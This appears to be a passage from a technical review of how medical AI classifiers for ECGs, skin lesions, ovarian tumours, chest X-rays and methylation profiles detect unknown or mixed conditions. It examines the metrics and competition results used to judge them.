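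*Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection* (Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 uncertainty methods on ECG recordings that last a day or more. Two kinds of ensemble whose members share much of their computation detected atrial fibrillation best and rejected the fewest segments. One of the test collections also labels atrial flutter, a related but more regular rhythm, which the study counted as atrial fibrillation. That is reasonable for screening, but because neither training collection labels flutter separately, the study could also have used it to test the methods on a rhythm the classifier had no label for.

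### Testing three groups at once

A better test would keep correct answers, ordinary errors and unknown conditions apart. The usual AUROC for unknown conditions blends two comparisons. If a share $e$ of the answers on known recordings is wrong, then

$$A_{\text{unknown vs known}} = (1-e)\,A_{\text{unknown vs correct}} + e\,A_{\text{unknown vs error}}$$

For the deep ensemble's variance score, the value on the left is 0.778 for heart attacks, and $e$ is about 0.20. The straight-line estimate from the single threshold gives an AUROC of about 0.53 for heart attacks against ordinary errors, which implies about 0.84 against correct answers. A score can therefore have a respectable overall AUROC and still be barely better than guessing at telling an unknown disease from an ordinary error.

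The formula also shows that the overall figure depends on the classifier's accuracy. With the same two AUROCs but 39 percent errors, as on the German recordings, the figure would fall to 0.72 even if the scores for heart attacks stayed the same. *A Call to Reflect* recommends leaving out misclassified known inputs when testing on unseen classes, so that they don't distract from the comparison. This gives a cleaner figure, 0.84 in the example, but it removes the cases a cardiologist would find hardest to distinguish from an unknown disease.

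A three-way test would report the AUROC for each pair of groups and the share of each group that the system flags at a single threshold chosen without the unknown cases. All three groups should come from the same hospitals and devices. Separate results for each unknown disease would also help, because the scores ranked so differently on heart attacks and hypertrophy. Given the number of recordings in each group, a hospital could then work out how many would be flagged in its own mix of patients, as in the 1,000-recording example.

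Researchers could also use such a test to evaluate systems that give two scores, one for doubt about the known labels and one for unfamiliarity. The retinal study by Leibig and colleagues is a step toward this, using dropout to detect hard cases and an autoencoder to detect images that don't belong. A system like this could show the cardiologist whether a case was flagged for doubt or for unfamiliarity, and researchers could count how often that reason was correct.

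When a recording can have several labels, "wrong" also needs a definition. Under the ECG study's strict standard, a classifier that finds atrial fibrillation but misses a premature beat has made an error, although most of its report is useful. The patient with atrial fibrillation and a scar from an old heart attack needs a fourth group, because the classifier can be right about every condition it was trained to recognize and still miss the heart attack.

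## Experiments on mixed recordings

Researchers have rarely tested mixed recordings separately. In *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems showcased for cardiology*, Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues made an early case for handling them. They ask that a system tell the user when it has no correct answer for a recording, and that it still detect the known conditions when a recording also contains unknown ones. Read strictly, these requirements allow a system to report the third patient's atrial fibrillation and omit the heart attack scar.

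### A pacemaker rhythm alongside atrial fibrillation

The system of Elul and colleagues has ten outputs, but none for a paced rhythm, a heartbeat driven by a pacemaker. In the 30- or 60-second segments they show, all ten outputs stay below the threshold when a segment contains only a paced rhythm. When a segment contains both atrial fibrillation and a paced rhythm, only the atrial fibrillation output passes the threshold.

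The system therefore identifies the known rhythm despite the unknown one, which is half of what the clinic wants. But it would report the same thing for a patient with atrial fibrillation alone. Monte Carlo dropout also gives each output an error bar, but the bars measure uncertainty about the ten listed rhythms, which don't include the paced rhythm.

These are single examples, so they don't show how often the system succeeds. Barandas and colleagues object that Elul and colleagues did not evaluate the system on multi-label datasets. The published detection rates do include segments with several rhythms, since Elul's team discarded none, but they pool segments with and without an unlisted rhythm.

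Those rates vary widely between rhythms. The system missed 44 percent of atrial fibrillation but, with the same limit on false positives, detected 98 percent of test segments with ventricular bigeminy (a premature beat after every normal one). An all-negative result therefore multiplies the odds that a segment is purely unknown, rather than atrial fibrillation alone, by at most about 2.3 (1/0.44).

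Looser thresholds help only a little. At a setting with 3 to 4 percent false positives, the system detected 66 percent of atrial fibrillation, and the factor rose to 2.9. The system detected only about 1 percent of the 56 test segments with idioventricular rhythm, a slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, even though that rhythm was on the classifier's list. A listed condition can therefore still be unknown in practice.

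Elul and colleagues added a separate indicator for recordings from unfamiliar datasets. At one setting, it rejected 95 percent of samples from datasets not used in training, but also 60 percent of samples from the training datasets. The indicator learned to recognise the source of a recording, so it does little to detect mixed recordings from a familiar clinic.

### Mixed recordings already in the data

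Barandas and colleagues removed mixtures from their two unknown groups, but not from the foreign recordings they used to test ordinary diagnosis. Of those recordings, about 50% include a condition outside the nine, 40% show only normal rhythm, and 10% show only known abnormalities.

Barandas and colleagues suspect that these mixtures contributed to the classifier's poorer performance abroad. Comparing its accuracy on the 500 and the 100 would test this, but they report only one figure for each collection.

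Some of the recordings counted as mixed may combine an unknown condition with only a normal rhythm, not a known disease. Of the 20,214 German recordings, 18,058 were labeled as normal rhythm, which can occur in a heart scarred by an old heart attack. A recording of such a heart in normal rhythm is much closer to a purely unknown recording than one that also shows atrial fibrillation. Barandas and colleagues found that the three collections used the normal-rhythm label differently, and kept only some of the German recordings that had it.

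### Four withheld groups of heart disease

In their two studies, Ibrahim and colleagues keep mixed recordings in the test set. Both studies use a version of the German PTB-XL collection with 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients. Its labels fall into five broad groups: normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy, and ST/T change (an altered ST segment or T wave).

In their 2026 study, Ibrahim and colleagues withheld one disease group at a time. They removed every training recording with that label, including those that also had a known label, and kept all such recordings in the test data. This avoids assigning a patient with two diseases to only one of them. The table shows the AUROCs.

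| Method | Hypertrophy | Conduction disturbance | ST/T change | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| Autoencoder | 0.781 | 0.655 | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.780 | 0.655 | 0.609 | 0.582 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.811 | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.697 |
| Normalising flow | 0.811 | 0.724 | 0.666 | 0.647 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.694 | 0.683 | 0.740 | 0.706 |
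| Deep ensemble | 0.691 | 0.685 | 0.732 | 0.692 |

The first five methods are filters, and the last two measure disagreement. Each figure averages five training runs of the version that did best on the test data, so all the figures somewhat overstate performance.

The best method depends on the disease. Filters do best on hypertrophy and conduction disturbance, while disagreement between the classifier's runs does best on ST/T change and, by a small margin, on heart attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues say this may be because a waveform familiar enough to pass a filter can still make the runs disagree about the known labels.

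Small differences in the table may not hold in other studies. In their 2025 study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that Deep SVDD detected heart attacks better than masked reconstruction, with AUROCs of 0.692 and 0.665. In the later study, masked reconstruction did better. The 2025 study also included a diffusion model, which had an AUROC of 0.764 for hypertrophy but only 0.518 for heart attacks.

Neither study reports mixed and purely unknown tracings separately. Mixtures must be common among the withheld cases, because 24 percent of all tracings in the collection belong to more than one group, and few of those are normal tracings. Many different pairs of AUROCs for mixed and purely unknown cases could produce the same pooled AUROC. If four in five hypertrophy cases were mixed, the ensemble's 0.69 could come from 0.85 on the purely unknown cases and 0.65 on the mixtures, or from 0.61 and 0.71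 respectively.

Even a high AUROC for mixtures alone could mislead. Suppose a detector doesn't respond to hypertrophy but scores every tracing with ST/T change higher than any normal one. If half the known tracings are normal and half show ST/T change, a tracing with both hypertrophy and ST/T change will outscore all the normal tracings and do no better than chance against the others, for an AUROC of 0.75. The detector would seem to detect hypertrophy when it was responding only to the ST/T change. This could have happened in the hypertrophy experiment, since a thickened heart muscle often alters the ST segment. A fair test would compare these mixtures with tracings that show ST/T change alone.

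These results are lower than those of Barandas and colleagues, who removed mixtures, but the gap may have nothing to do with mixtures. Their deep ensemble's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.751 for heart attacks and 0.787 for hypertrophy, while the same kind of score reached 0.692 and 0.691 with mixtures included. The hiding arguments predict a drop like this one of 0.06 to 0.10, but source shift probably raised the figures of Barandas and colleagues. The two teams also used different networks and different lists of known conditions.

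### What counts as a correct decision

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a complete system, in which Deep SVDD filtered the recordings before a classifier labeled them. They added electrode noise to about 16.5 percent of the test recordings. They counted a decision as correct if the system rejected a recording with noise or a withheld disease, or if it accepted any other recording and got all four remaining labels right.

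| Withheld group | Filter and classifier | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 65.0% (22.0% rejected) | 60.1% (28.5%) | 63.0% (26.5%) |
| Conduction disturbance | 65.1% (28.0%) | 60.9% (35.0%) | 63.3% (37.0%) |
| ST/T change | 61.6% (29.5%) | 62.8% (42.5%) | 62.4% (41.5%) |
| Heart attack | 62.6% (35.0%) | 62.5% (47.5%) | 61.6% (40.0%) |

The filter raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points compared with the same classifier without rejection. In the 2025 study, the largest gain was 21.0 points, with conduction disturbance withheld. Both sets of figures come from the rejection rate that worked best on the test data, so a clinic should expect smaller gains.

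Much of the gain may come from rejecting noisy recordings. Without rejection, every noisy recording counts as a wrong decision, so a filter that rejected all the noisy recordings and nothing else would gain about 16.5 points without detecting any disease. The real filter probably missed some of the noise, which in some recordings lasted only a second or so, and in that case some of the gain came from detecting diseases. But the total doesn't show how much, and a good noise detector could produce most of the gain.

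The scoring also counts rejecting a mixed tracing as correct, although the known condition then goes unreported. Accepting a tracing with a conduction disturbance and a withheld heart attack counts as an error, even if the system correctly reports the conduction disturbance. A system that reported the known condition and warned about another, as the third patient needs, could not earn extra credit.

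Keeping the known diagnosis would use little battery power. With the smaller of two classifier sizes, one run takes about 1.75 millijoules, and the whole system averages 1.93 to 6.99 millijoules per tracing. Also running the classifier on the rejected tracings would add only 0.4 to 0.6 millijoules to that average, keeping the total far below the 52.5 millijoules that Monte Carlo dropout needs for 30 runs. The device could then send the cardiologist a warning along with a provisional diagnosis.

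### Overlapping sounds

Audio experiments can be more controlled because researchers can make the mixtures themselves. In *Multi-Label Open-Set Audio Classification*, Sridhar and Cartwright (2023) took 7,600 recordings of single sounds from 89 classes and placed one to four of them in each ten-second scene. They then cut one-second clips around the sounds, which gave about 500,000 clips for each version of the dataset. In the five hardest versions, the models trained on 53 or 54 classes, and the rest appeared only in testing. The task was to decide whether a clip contained any unknown sound.

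The plain multi-label model reports an unknown sound when its highest probability is below a threshold. In theory, a clear known sound should keep that probability above the threshold even when an unknown sound is also present. Sridhar and Cartwright therefore also gave a classifier the original sounds one at a time, as if a perfect program had separated the mixture. This version reports an unknown sound if the highest probability for any of the separate sounds is low, so a known sound can't prevent it from detecting an unknown one.

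| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixture, with an output for each class | 57.4% |
| Mixture, with an output for each combination of classes | 59.1% |
| Sounds separated by a trained network | 54.3% |
| Original sounds, labelled only as a group | 59.7% |
| Original sounds, labelled one by one | 61.1% |

Perfect separation raised accuracy by less than 4 points. OpenMax, a second decision rule that lowers the classifier's confidence on inputs far from its training examples, gave 61.2 or 61.3 percent accuracy with the original sounds. Separation helped more with naming the known sounds, raising the F1 score from 0.449 to 0.581.

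The small gain doesn't prove that hiding is a minor problem. If classes were equally common, about 40 percent of single-sound clips would contain an unknown sound, so always answering "known" would be right 60 percent of the time. With two sounds of different origin, about 64 percent of clips would contain an unknown, so always answering "unknown" would be right about 64 percent of the time. The models' accuracies are close to these figures. If a classifier can barely recognise an unknown sound by itself, adding a known sound can't reduce its detection ability by much.

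Separation also creates more chances for false alarms. If the classifier wrongly rejects 10 percent of known sounds and its errors are independent, a clip containing three known sounds has a 27 percent chance of a false alarm. This may have cancelled part of the benefit of separation.

Accuracy was lower with real separation than with no separation. The separating network produced eight estimated sounds per clip, and Sridhar and Cartwright kept the loudest ones, up to the true number of sounds in the clip, which a working system would not have. Any errors in the separation also carried over to the classifier.

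Separation faces a more basic obstacle in ECGs, because atrial fibrillation and a scar, for example, don't produce separate signals that add together as sounds do. The fibrillation makes the timing of the beats irregular, and the scar changes the shape of those same beats. Separation might work better for a pacemaker's electrical spikes, which are closer to an added signal.

### Scoring parts of a recording

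Yin, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSlot*, look for separate objects within a photograph. They define a mixed problem in which every test image with an unknown object also contains one from a known class, and argue that a single score for the whole image can depend too heavily on the known object. Their network represents the image as "slots", lists of numbers that each tend to describe one kind of object and its location. A shared classifier makes a prediction for each slot, and each prediction gets its own unfamiliarity score.

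The training labels give the classes in an image but not which slot represents each class, so the method pairs slots with labels to minimize the total loss. If an image has seven slots and two labelled objects, the other five slots contain background or nothing useful. Background doesn't match any known class, so it could be mistaken for an unknown object. A second small network learns to identify these slots, and the method heavily penalizes pairing one of them with a real label.

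Yin and colleagues report that their method detects unknown objects mixed with known ones considerably better than earlier methods, and that it also performs strongly on ordinary benchmarks. This is the most encouraging evidence for scoring parts of an image separately, but it comes from photographs, where objects usually occupy different places. In a medical image, a method would also have to avoid mistaking healthy tissue for an unknown disease.

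An ECG system could score short stretches of a tracing in the same way. Suppose a 60-second segment shows atrial fibrillation except for ten seconds of paced rhythm. If the system splits the segment into twelve five-second windows, two of them may contain only the paced rhythm, and the all-negative rule could flag those. Scoring each window separately also produces more false alarms. If each window has a 2 percent false-alarm rate and errors are independent, about 22 percent of segments without an unknown rhythm will get a flag. To keep that figure at 5 percent, the rate per window must be about 0.4 percent, and with a threshold that strict the system will miss more unknown rhythms.

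Short windows wouldn't help with the patient who has the scar, because every window would contain both the fibrillation and the scar. They also remove context. Atrial fibrillation shows up partly as irregular gaps between beats, and two or three beats are too few to show that the gaps are irregular. Similarly, Kahya and colleagues' brain tumour detector did much worse when it scored small patches without a summary of the whole slide.

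An ECG system might instead give one score for the rhythm and another for the shape of the beats. Saranrittichai and colleagues tested a similar design on digits, and separate scores for shape and colour worked poorly when each shape came in only one colour during training. Doubling the number of shape-colour combinations raised the combined measure of naming and rejection only from 36.0 to 44.5 percent, far below the result with all combinations. The ECG system would therefore probably need training tracings in which each known rhythm occurs with many beat shapes.

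### Using each known label as a practice unknown

Wang, Hang and Zhang observe in *Multi-Label Open Set Recognition* (2024) that unknown labels almost always occur together with known ones. Items with an unknown label can therefore lie in the same dense regions as familiar items, where a detector of isolated points will miss them. Their method, SLAN, instead checks whether two estimates of an item's labels conflict.

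Applied to the nine-condition classifier, it would work as follows. The method describes a new tracing as a weighted sum of a few training tracings. For each known condition $k$, it sets that condition aside and estimates the other eight labels from those training tracings, which gives $f^k$. The classifier produces its own estimate $z$ of all nine labels, and removing condition $k$ from it gives $P_k z$. During training, the method pulls the two estimates together for tracings without condition $k$, but not for tracings with it. A large difference,

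$$\lVert f^k - P_k z \rVert^2 > \rho_k,$$

is therefore a sign that the tracing shows something besides the other eight conditions. The default threshold $\rho_k$ is the value that 80 percent of training tracings with condition $k$ exceed. The method runs this test for each of the nine conditions and reports an unknown one if at least five tests exceed their thresholds.

Wang, Hang and Zhang tested SLAN on nine datasets from outside medicine. They treated half the labels as known, trained on items with no unknown label, and added unknown labels to the test data in steps. SLAN beat three general anomaly detectors in 83 percent of the comparisons. On a photograph collection with seven unknown labels, its F-measure was 0.653, against 0.496 for the best of the three. On another dataset it was slightly behind, with 0.277 against 0.282.

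These values are hard to interpret because an F-measure depends on how common each group is. A rule that puts every item in the group being scored gets 0.67 if that group makes up half the data. The comparison also leaves out simple scores from a multi-label classifier, such as entropy or JointEnergy, which would have been stronger baselines. Like the ECG studies, it pools items that have only unknown labels with items that have both known and unknown labels.

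The experiment does test whether an unknown label makes the known ones harder to identify, which the ECG studies leave open. It measures ranking loss, the share of pairs in which an absent label ranks above a present one. On one dataset, SLAN's ranking loss rose from 0.187 with no unknown labels to 0.332 with seven. On another, it rose only from 0.114 to 0.123 with fourteen. Interference can therefore be serious or negligible, depending on the data. Some of the increase may have other causes, because the training data excluded every item with an unknown label, and those items may also differ in other ways.

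Wang, Rui and Zhang use reciprocal points instead of estimated labels in *Classifier-induced Reciprocal Points for Multi-label Open-set Recognition*. In single-label recognition, a reciprocal point represents everything outside a given class, so a network can learn what lies outside the class as well as what belongs to it. This could suit mixed recordings if the method can apply the idea to one label without the recording's other labels affecting the result.

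### The same scar with and without fibrillation

To measure how much a known condition hides an unknown one, researchers would need four groups of patients from the same hospitals and devices.

| | No atrial fibrillation | Atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| **No old heart attack** | Normal tracings | Known condition only |
| **Old heart attack** | Purely unknown | Mixed |

Comparing the bottom group with the top one in each column gives an AUROC for detecting the scar. If the AUROC is 0.80 without fibrillation and 0.60 with it, the known condition has removed two thirds of the detector's advantage over chance. Comparing within columns prevents the fibrillation itself from raising the score and being mistaken for detection of the scar. The right-hand column would also show whether the classifier detects atrial fibrillation less often when a scar is present.

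Much of the data already exists. Barandas and colleagues trained their classifier on Chinese recordings, so all four groups could come from the German collection, which has 1,514 recordings with atrial fibrillation. If 300 of these also showed an old heart attack, an AUROC of 0.70 in the right-hand column would have a margin of error of about ±0.035. With only a tenth of the data, as in the usual PTB-XL test set, the margin would be about ±0.11, and only a very large effect would be detectable. Ibrahim and colleagues could also make a rougher comparison by splitting their existing test results by the other diseases each tracing shows.

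Patients with both atrial fibrillation and a heart attack may have larger scars than patients with a heart attack alone, which would make the unknown condition easier to detect in the mixed group and could hide the effect. Repeated tracings from the same person would reduce this problem. In some patients atrial fibrillation comes and goes while the scar remains, so one person can provide one tracing with only the unknown condition and another with both. PTB-XL has 2,930 more tracings than patients and may contain a few such pairs, but a hospital's archive of repeat ECGs would be a better source.

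## Hidden competition cases and systems in clinical use

In nearly all the experiments so far, the people who built a detector also chose which conditions it should treat as unknown. In competitions, the organisers choose the unknown conditions and keep the test labels secret, so entrants can't check their own predictions. In clinical use, the unknown conditions depend on which patients arrive, so nobody chooses them.

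### Skin lesions outside eight categories

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a contest on photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that removes reflections from the skin. Entrants received 25,331 training images in eight diagnostic categories. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images showed conditions absent from training. Most of these showed scars and benign inflammatory diseases. Entrants had to assign all 2,047 to a ninth category, "not trained", which they knew about in advance. One team's paper, *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, lists this category among the problems the contest posed.

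*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the results of 64 teams. The top algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 63.6 percent, which is the share of images it classified correctly in each of the nine categories, averaged across categories. It recognised only 1.6 percent of the images of unknown conditions, so its average on the eight known ones must have been about 71 percent.

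The entrants tried several of the approaches described earlier. Some treated low outputs for all eight categories as a sign of an unknown condition, and others used entropy. The winning team trained on extra images it had collected of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes. Training on rare conditions had helped Roy and colleagues, but their rare cases came from the same clinics as the common ones. The winning team's extra images came from elsewhere, so its network may have learned to recognise their source instead of their unfamiliar content.

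The 25 leading algorithms put an average of 11 percent of the unknown images in the ninth category. Combalia and colleagues compare this with the one in nine expected from guessing, but the algorithms did not use the nine categories equally often. It would be better to compare it with how often they put images of known conditions there.

| What the image showed | Share classified as "not trained" |
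|---|---|
| Unknown conditions | 11% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 8.1% |
| Dermatofibroma (a benign nodule) | 7.0% |
| Actinic keratosis (sun damage that can become cancer) | 6.9% |
| Benign keratosis | 5.2% |
| Vascular lesions | 4.7% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3.7% |
| Melanoma | 2.8% |
| Moles | 1.8% |

The algorithms flagged unknown conditions six times as often as moles, but only slightly more often than squamous cell carcinomas. They also flagged unusual examples of known conditions, such as moles without pigment. They classified only 35 percent of these moles correctly and put 9.9 percent in the ninth category, almost as high a rate as for the unknown conditions. The flag responds to hard cases of known diseases nearly as much as to new diseases, a difficulty that Barandas and colleagues' ECG scores shared.

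Converting the contest result to an AUROC allows a rough comparison with earlier experiments. The average false-alarm rate over the eight known categories is 5 percent. If the scores of known and unknown images followed bell curves of equal width, detecting 11 percent of unknown images at that rate would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.62. The simplest detector in Roy and colleagues' skin experiment had an AUROC of 0.72, which under the same assumption means detecting about 21 percent at the same false-alarm rate. The contest result is therefore worse than expected from the earlier experiments, although the gap is smaller than it appears from the 1.6 percent figure.

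The scoring rule also discouraged entrants from flagging images as unknown. Each category counts for one ninth of balanced accuracy, so losing one percentage point on all eight known categories cancels a gain of eight points on the unknown one. An algorithm that never used the unknown category lost at most 11 points of balanced accuracy. The ranking therefore favoured ignoring the unknown conditions unless an entrant had a good detector, and no entrant had one. The three best algorithms averaged 1 percent accuracy on the unknown images, against 6 percent for all submissions.

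### What the unknown lesions were mistaken for

The leading algorithms classified 47 percent of the unknown images as cancer: 32 percent as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8 percent as melanoma and 6.9 percent as squamous cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues attribute the basal cell carcinoma errors mainly to colour, because these cancers are pink and so are most of the unknown lesions. The errors varied by condition in a way that supports this explanation. The algorithms classified 44 percent of scars as basal cell carcinoma, but they most often mistook harmless variations in skin colour for melanoma, at 31 percent.

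For an unknown disease, a classifier therefore doesn't usually spread probability evenly over the known ones, although the maximum-probability score relies on that assumption. The unknown disease often shares a conspicuous feature with a known one and receives that diagnosis. In this contest, the likely harm was an unnecessary biopsy, which would at least have alerted a doctor to the mistake. A contest with unknown cancers that resembled moles would have tested the more dangerous error of missing a cancer.

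Eighteen dermatologists classified images from the same test set, giving 2,460 answers. They put 26 percent of the unknown images in the right category, far more than the algorithms did, so these images contain information the algorithms failed to use. But dermatologists have seen hundreds of cases of some conditions counted as unknown, such as scars and psoriasis, so the comparison doesn't show how well people recognise diseases that are new to them.

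All the unknown images seem to come from the Barcelona collection, which also supplied many of the training images, so a detector could gain little by recognising which clinic an image came from. On known conditions, the median balanced accuracy across all submissions was 68 percent for images from the Vienna collection but only 49 percent for those from Barcelona. Including the unknown conditions reduced the Barcelona figure to 42 percent.

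### Rare ovarian tumours

The UBC-OCEAN challenge, run by the University of British Columbia on the competition website Kaggle, asked entrants to classify microscope images of ovarian cancer. The material came from 24 centres. The training set had 538 images of the five main subtypes. The two test sets, with 437 and 1,488 images, also contained a total of 147 outliers, rare subtypes and normal tissue that entrants had to label "other". The final ranking used only the larger test set, on which entrants received no feedback during the competition.

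This separation matters because, among 35,279 submissions from 1,326 teams, some would have done well on the smaller set by luck. The ten best entries had a balanced accuracy of 61 to 68 percent on the smaller set and 58 to 66 percent on the larger one, so luck and over-tuning seem to have inflated the leading scores only slightly.

Owkin's *UBC Ocean Kaggle competition* (2024) is the winning team's own account of its method. The team took a network that others at the company had already trained on a large collection of tumour slides, and fitted 750 small classifiers to its features. It labelled an image as an outlier if the combined prediction had high entropy. This simple uncertainty score was good enough to win against more than a thousand teams, which fits the ECG comparison by Barandas and colleagues, where entropy did as well as scores designed for OOD detection.

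The winning entry's published result is a single figure for six categories, so it doesn't show how many outliers the entry detected. A balanced accuracy of 66 percent could mean 79 percent on the five known subtypes and no outliers detected, or 59 percent on the known subtypes and every outlier detected. The second extreme is unlikely, because *A comprehensive evaluation of histopathology foundation models for ovarian cancer subtype classification* reports balanced accuracies of 75 and 80 percent in two tests on known subtypes, one of which used OCEAN images. If the winning entry reached 75 percent on the known subtypes, it detected only about 21 percent of the outliers, and if it reached 70 percent, it detected about 46 percent. The hidden images may have been harder to classify than the public ones, so 46 percent is quite possible.

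Some images of known subtypes could also trigger an outlier warning for good reason. Two pathologists who reviewed 100 OCEAN slides for the same evaluation found eight with large pieces punched out for other tests, two that were almost entirely dead tissue, and one that the scanner had assembled wrongly. A laboratory would probably want a person to look at these slides, but the competition would count a warning on them as a mistake.

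The secrecy that made the contest fair also limits what researchers can learn from it. The public training images contain no outliers, so *Development and Evaluation of a Deep Learning Model for Ovarian Cancer*, which used all 538, could test only the five known subtypes. The competition would provide much stronger evidence about unknown conditions if the organisers published the winning entries' results for the 147 outliers alone and the number of false alarms on each known subtype.

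### Naming a finding and flagging one

Chest X-rays are closer to the ECG problem because one image often shows several findings. The CXR-LT challenges (short for "chest X-ray, long-tailed", meaning that a few findings are common and many are rare) include findings for which entrants get no training labels. Entrants know the names of these findings, so the challenges don't test detection of unknown conditions. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), an entrant's paper, describes the task as predicting six findings without any supervised examples.

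Suppose the six include goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland. An image-text model scores each description separately, so an enlarged heart in the same X-ray need not change the score for goitre. Scoring named conditions this way therefore avoids much of the problem with a single familiarity score for the whole image, where one finding can hide another. A system that flags unknown conditions has to detect the goitre without a description of it, but doesn't have to identify it.

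A hospital could extend a classifier's list of conditions with little effort by naming new ones, but the list would still be far from complete. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, about a hundred times the 45 in its own challenge.

### Chest X-rays with unlabelled findings

The 2024 challenge allows the better comparison between known and unseen findings because it tested both on the same 78,946 images. It scored entrants by average precision. For each finding, the organisers ranked all images by predicted probability. At each image that showed the finding, they calculated the share of images up to and including that one that showed it, then averaged these shares. If two of four images show a goitre and the system ranks them first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, for an average precision of 0.83. A random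 ranking scores roughly the share of images with the finding, so rare findings tend to have low scores.

The best entry on the 40 known findings reached a mean average precision of 0.281, and the best on the five unseen findings reached 0.129. The latter entry scored 0.359 on abnormalities of the hilum (where vessels and airways enter the lung) and 0.205 on scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine), but only 0.013 on bullae (large air pockets in the lung). AUROC gives a fairer comparison between known and unseen findings because average precision depends on how common each finding is. The highest mean AUROC among the leading entries was 0.849 for known findings and 0.744 for unseen ones.

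A good ranking did not always produce usable yes-or-no predictions. With a probability cut-off of 0.5, the winning entry had an F1 score of zero for hilar abnormalities, even though it ranked those images fairly well. Another entry ranked them less accurately but had an F1 score of 0.289. Without labelled examples of a finding, an entrant can't tell which probability should count as a "yes", and neither could a clinic that added a new description to its system.

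The entries did just as badly on some known findings. For pulmonary infarction, which was on the training list, the best four had an average precision of about 0.01, and two of them missed every case at the cut-off. Lin and colleagues report a best average of 0.136 for known findings that appear in less than 1 percent of training images, scarcely higher than for unseen findings. Putting a condition on the training list evidently helps little if the examples are few or poorly labelled.

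The "unseen" findings were also still in the training data. The training, development and test sets add up to all 377,110 images in the collection, so the organisers can't have removed the patients with scoliosis or bullae, and withheld only the labels. The winning team searched the radiology reports for examples of the unseen findings, which turned the task into learning from a few cases. Its score is still useful to a hospital that has old reports to search, but it doesn't show how well the system would detect a disease that none of those reports mentions.

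### Stricter rules and smaller test sets

The organisers tightened the rules in the next round. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 142,928 training images labelled for 30 findings, and six unseen findings: enlarged lymph nodes, bullae, goitre, infarction, low bone density and scoliosis. Entrants could describe the unseen findings in words but could not train on images labelled with them. Radiologists had reviewed the test labels, whereas software had extracted most of the 2024 labels from radiology reports.

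The best entry scored 0.5854 on the known findings and 0.4315 on the unseen ones, where the third-placed entry scored 0.2235. The best score on unseen findings has more than tripled since 2024, but detection did not necessarily improve that much, because the new test had only 384 images, chosen to contain rare findings. Scoliosis alone was present in 245 of the 305 images from a Spanish hospital. Based on the published counts, a random ranking would average at least 0.14 over the six findings. The best entry was clearly better than that, and the third was not far above it.

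The other 79 images came from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health, and every entrant did better on them than on the Spanish images. This is surprising because classifiers usually do worse on images from a different hospital. Dong and colleagues suggest that how they selected the images may explain it. Two radiologists reviewed 159 candidates and disagreed about 53. The final set included only images in which the two agreed on a finding or a third radiologist confirmed one, which probably excluded many ambiguous cases. The two hospitals' sets also differed in how common each finding was.

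This selection also makes the American images useless for measuring a warning flag, because all 79 show an unseen finding and a system that flagged every image would always be right. To test flagging, the organisers would need to add images with only known findings and also ask for the probability that each image shows an abnormality outside the 30. They could then compare mixed images with images that show only the same known findings. The radiologists' lists of findings for the Spanish images already contain most of the information needed.

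Entrants could even use the training labels to practise detecting unlisted conditions. "Normal" is one of the 30 labels, so a healthy chest has a positive label. An image whose only abnormality is outside the list has no positive label, and Dong and colleagues warn that such an image must not be read as normal. A developer could use these images to train an output for "some other abnormality". Images that also show known findings are less useful for this because their labels include only those findings, as with unlabelled heart attacks in ECG training data.

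The 2024 organisers had run into the same problem with an older label, "No Finding", which meant only that an image showed nothing on the list at the time. Whenever they extended the list, some images labelled "No Finding" turned out to show one of the added findings. They replaced the label with "Normal", for images whose reports mentioned no heart or lung abnormality.

One of the 2026 teams had a sensible way to choose its settings without examples of the unseen findings. It trained on 24 of the 30 known findings and treated the other six as unseen, using three different splits in total. ECG researchers could do the same with their known conditions.

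### Tumour samples that misled a classifier in use

Competition organisers choose the mix of cases in their tests. About 25 percent of the ISIC test images showed unknown conditions, as did 8 percent of the OCEAN test images and all of the American X-rays. These figures are not estimates of how often a clinic sees such cases or how many flags its staff would have to check, which can only be measured with a system in use.

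Classifiers that identify tumours from DNA methylation are already in clinical use. They report a score for the best-matching tumour class, and a laboratory can disregard the result when the score is low. According to Alom and colleagues, this score does not reliably show whether a tumour belongs to any of the classes in the training data. For example, a classifier in clinical use misclassified the 33 hospital samples. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of known sarcomas, the new detector rejected 93.5 percent of these samples, or about 31.

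The 33 samples cannot show how often the deployed classifier fails, because they include only failures. With 33 false matches, the low-score rule would have caught 93 percent of tumours from outside the training data if the laboratory had received 500 of them, but only 34 percent if it had received 50. A useful report would therefore count the unknown tumours that the classifier correctly left unmatched as well as those it matched wrongly. It would also count the known tumours that received a low score, for instance because the sample contained little tumour tissue.

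Rejection rates measured in one hospital may not hold in another. Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, found that a threshold that rejected at most 10 percent of their own hospital's data rejected over half of the data from elsewhere, and that the classifier was no more accurate on the outside cases it accepted. A sudden rise in rejections may therefore come from a new staining method rather than a new disease. Staff might also raise the threshold to reduce the extra work, which would let more unknown conditions through.

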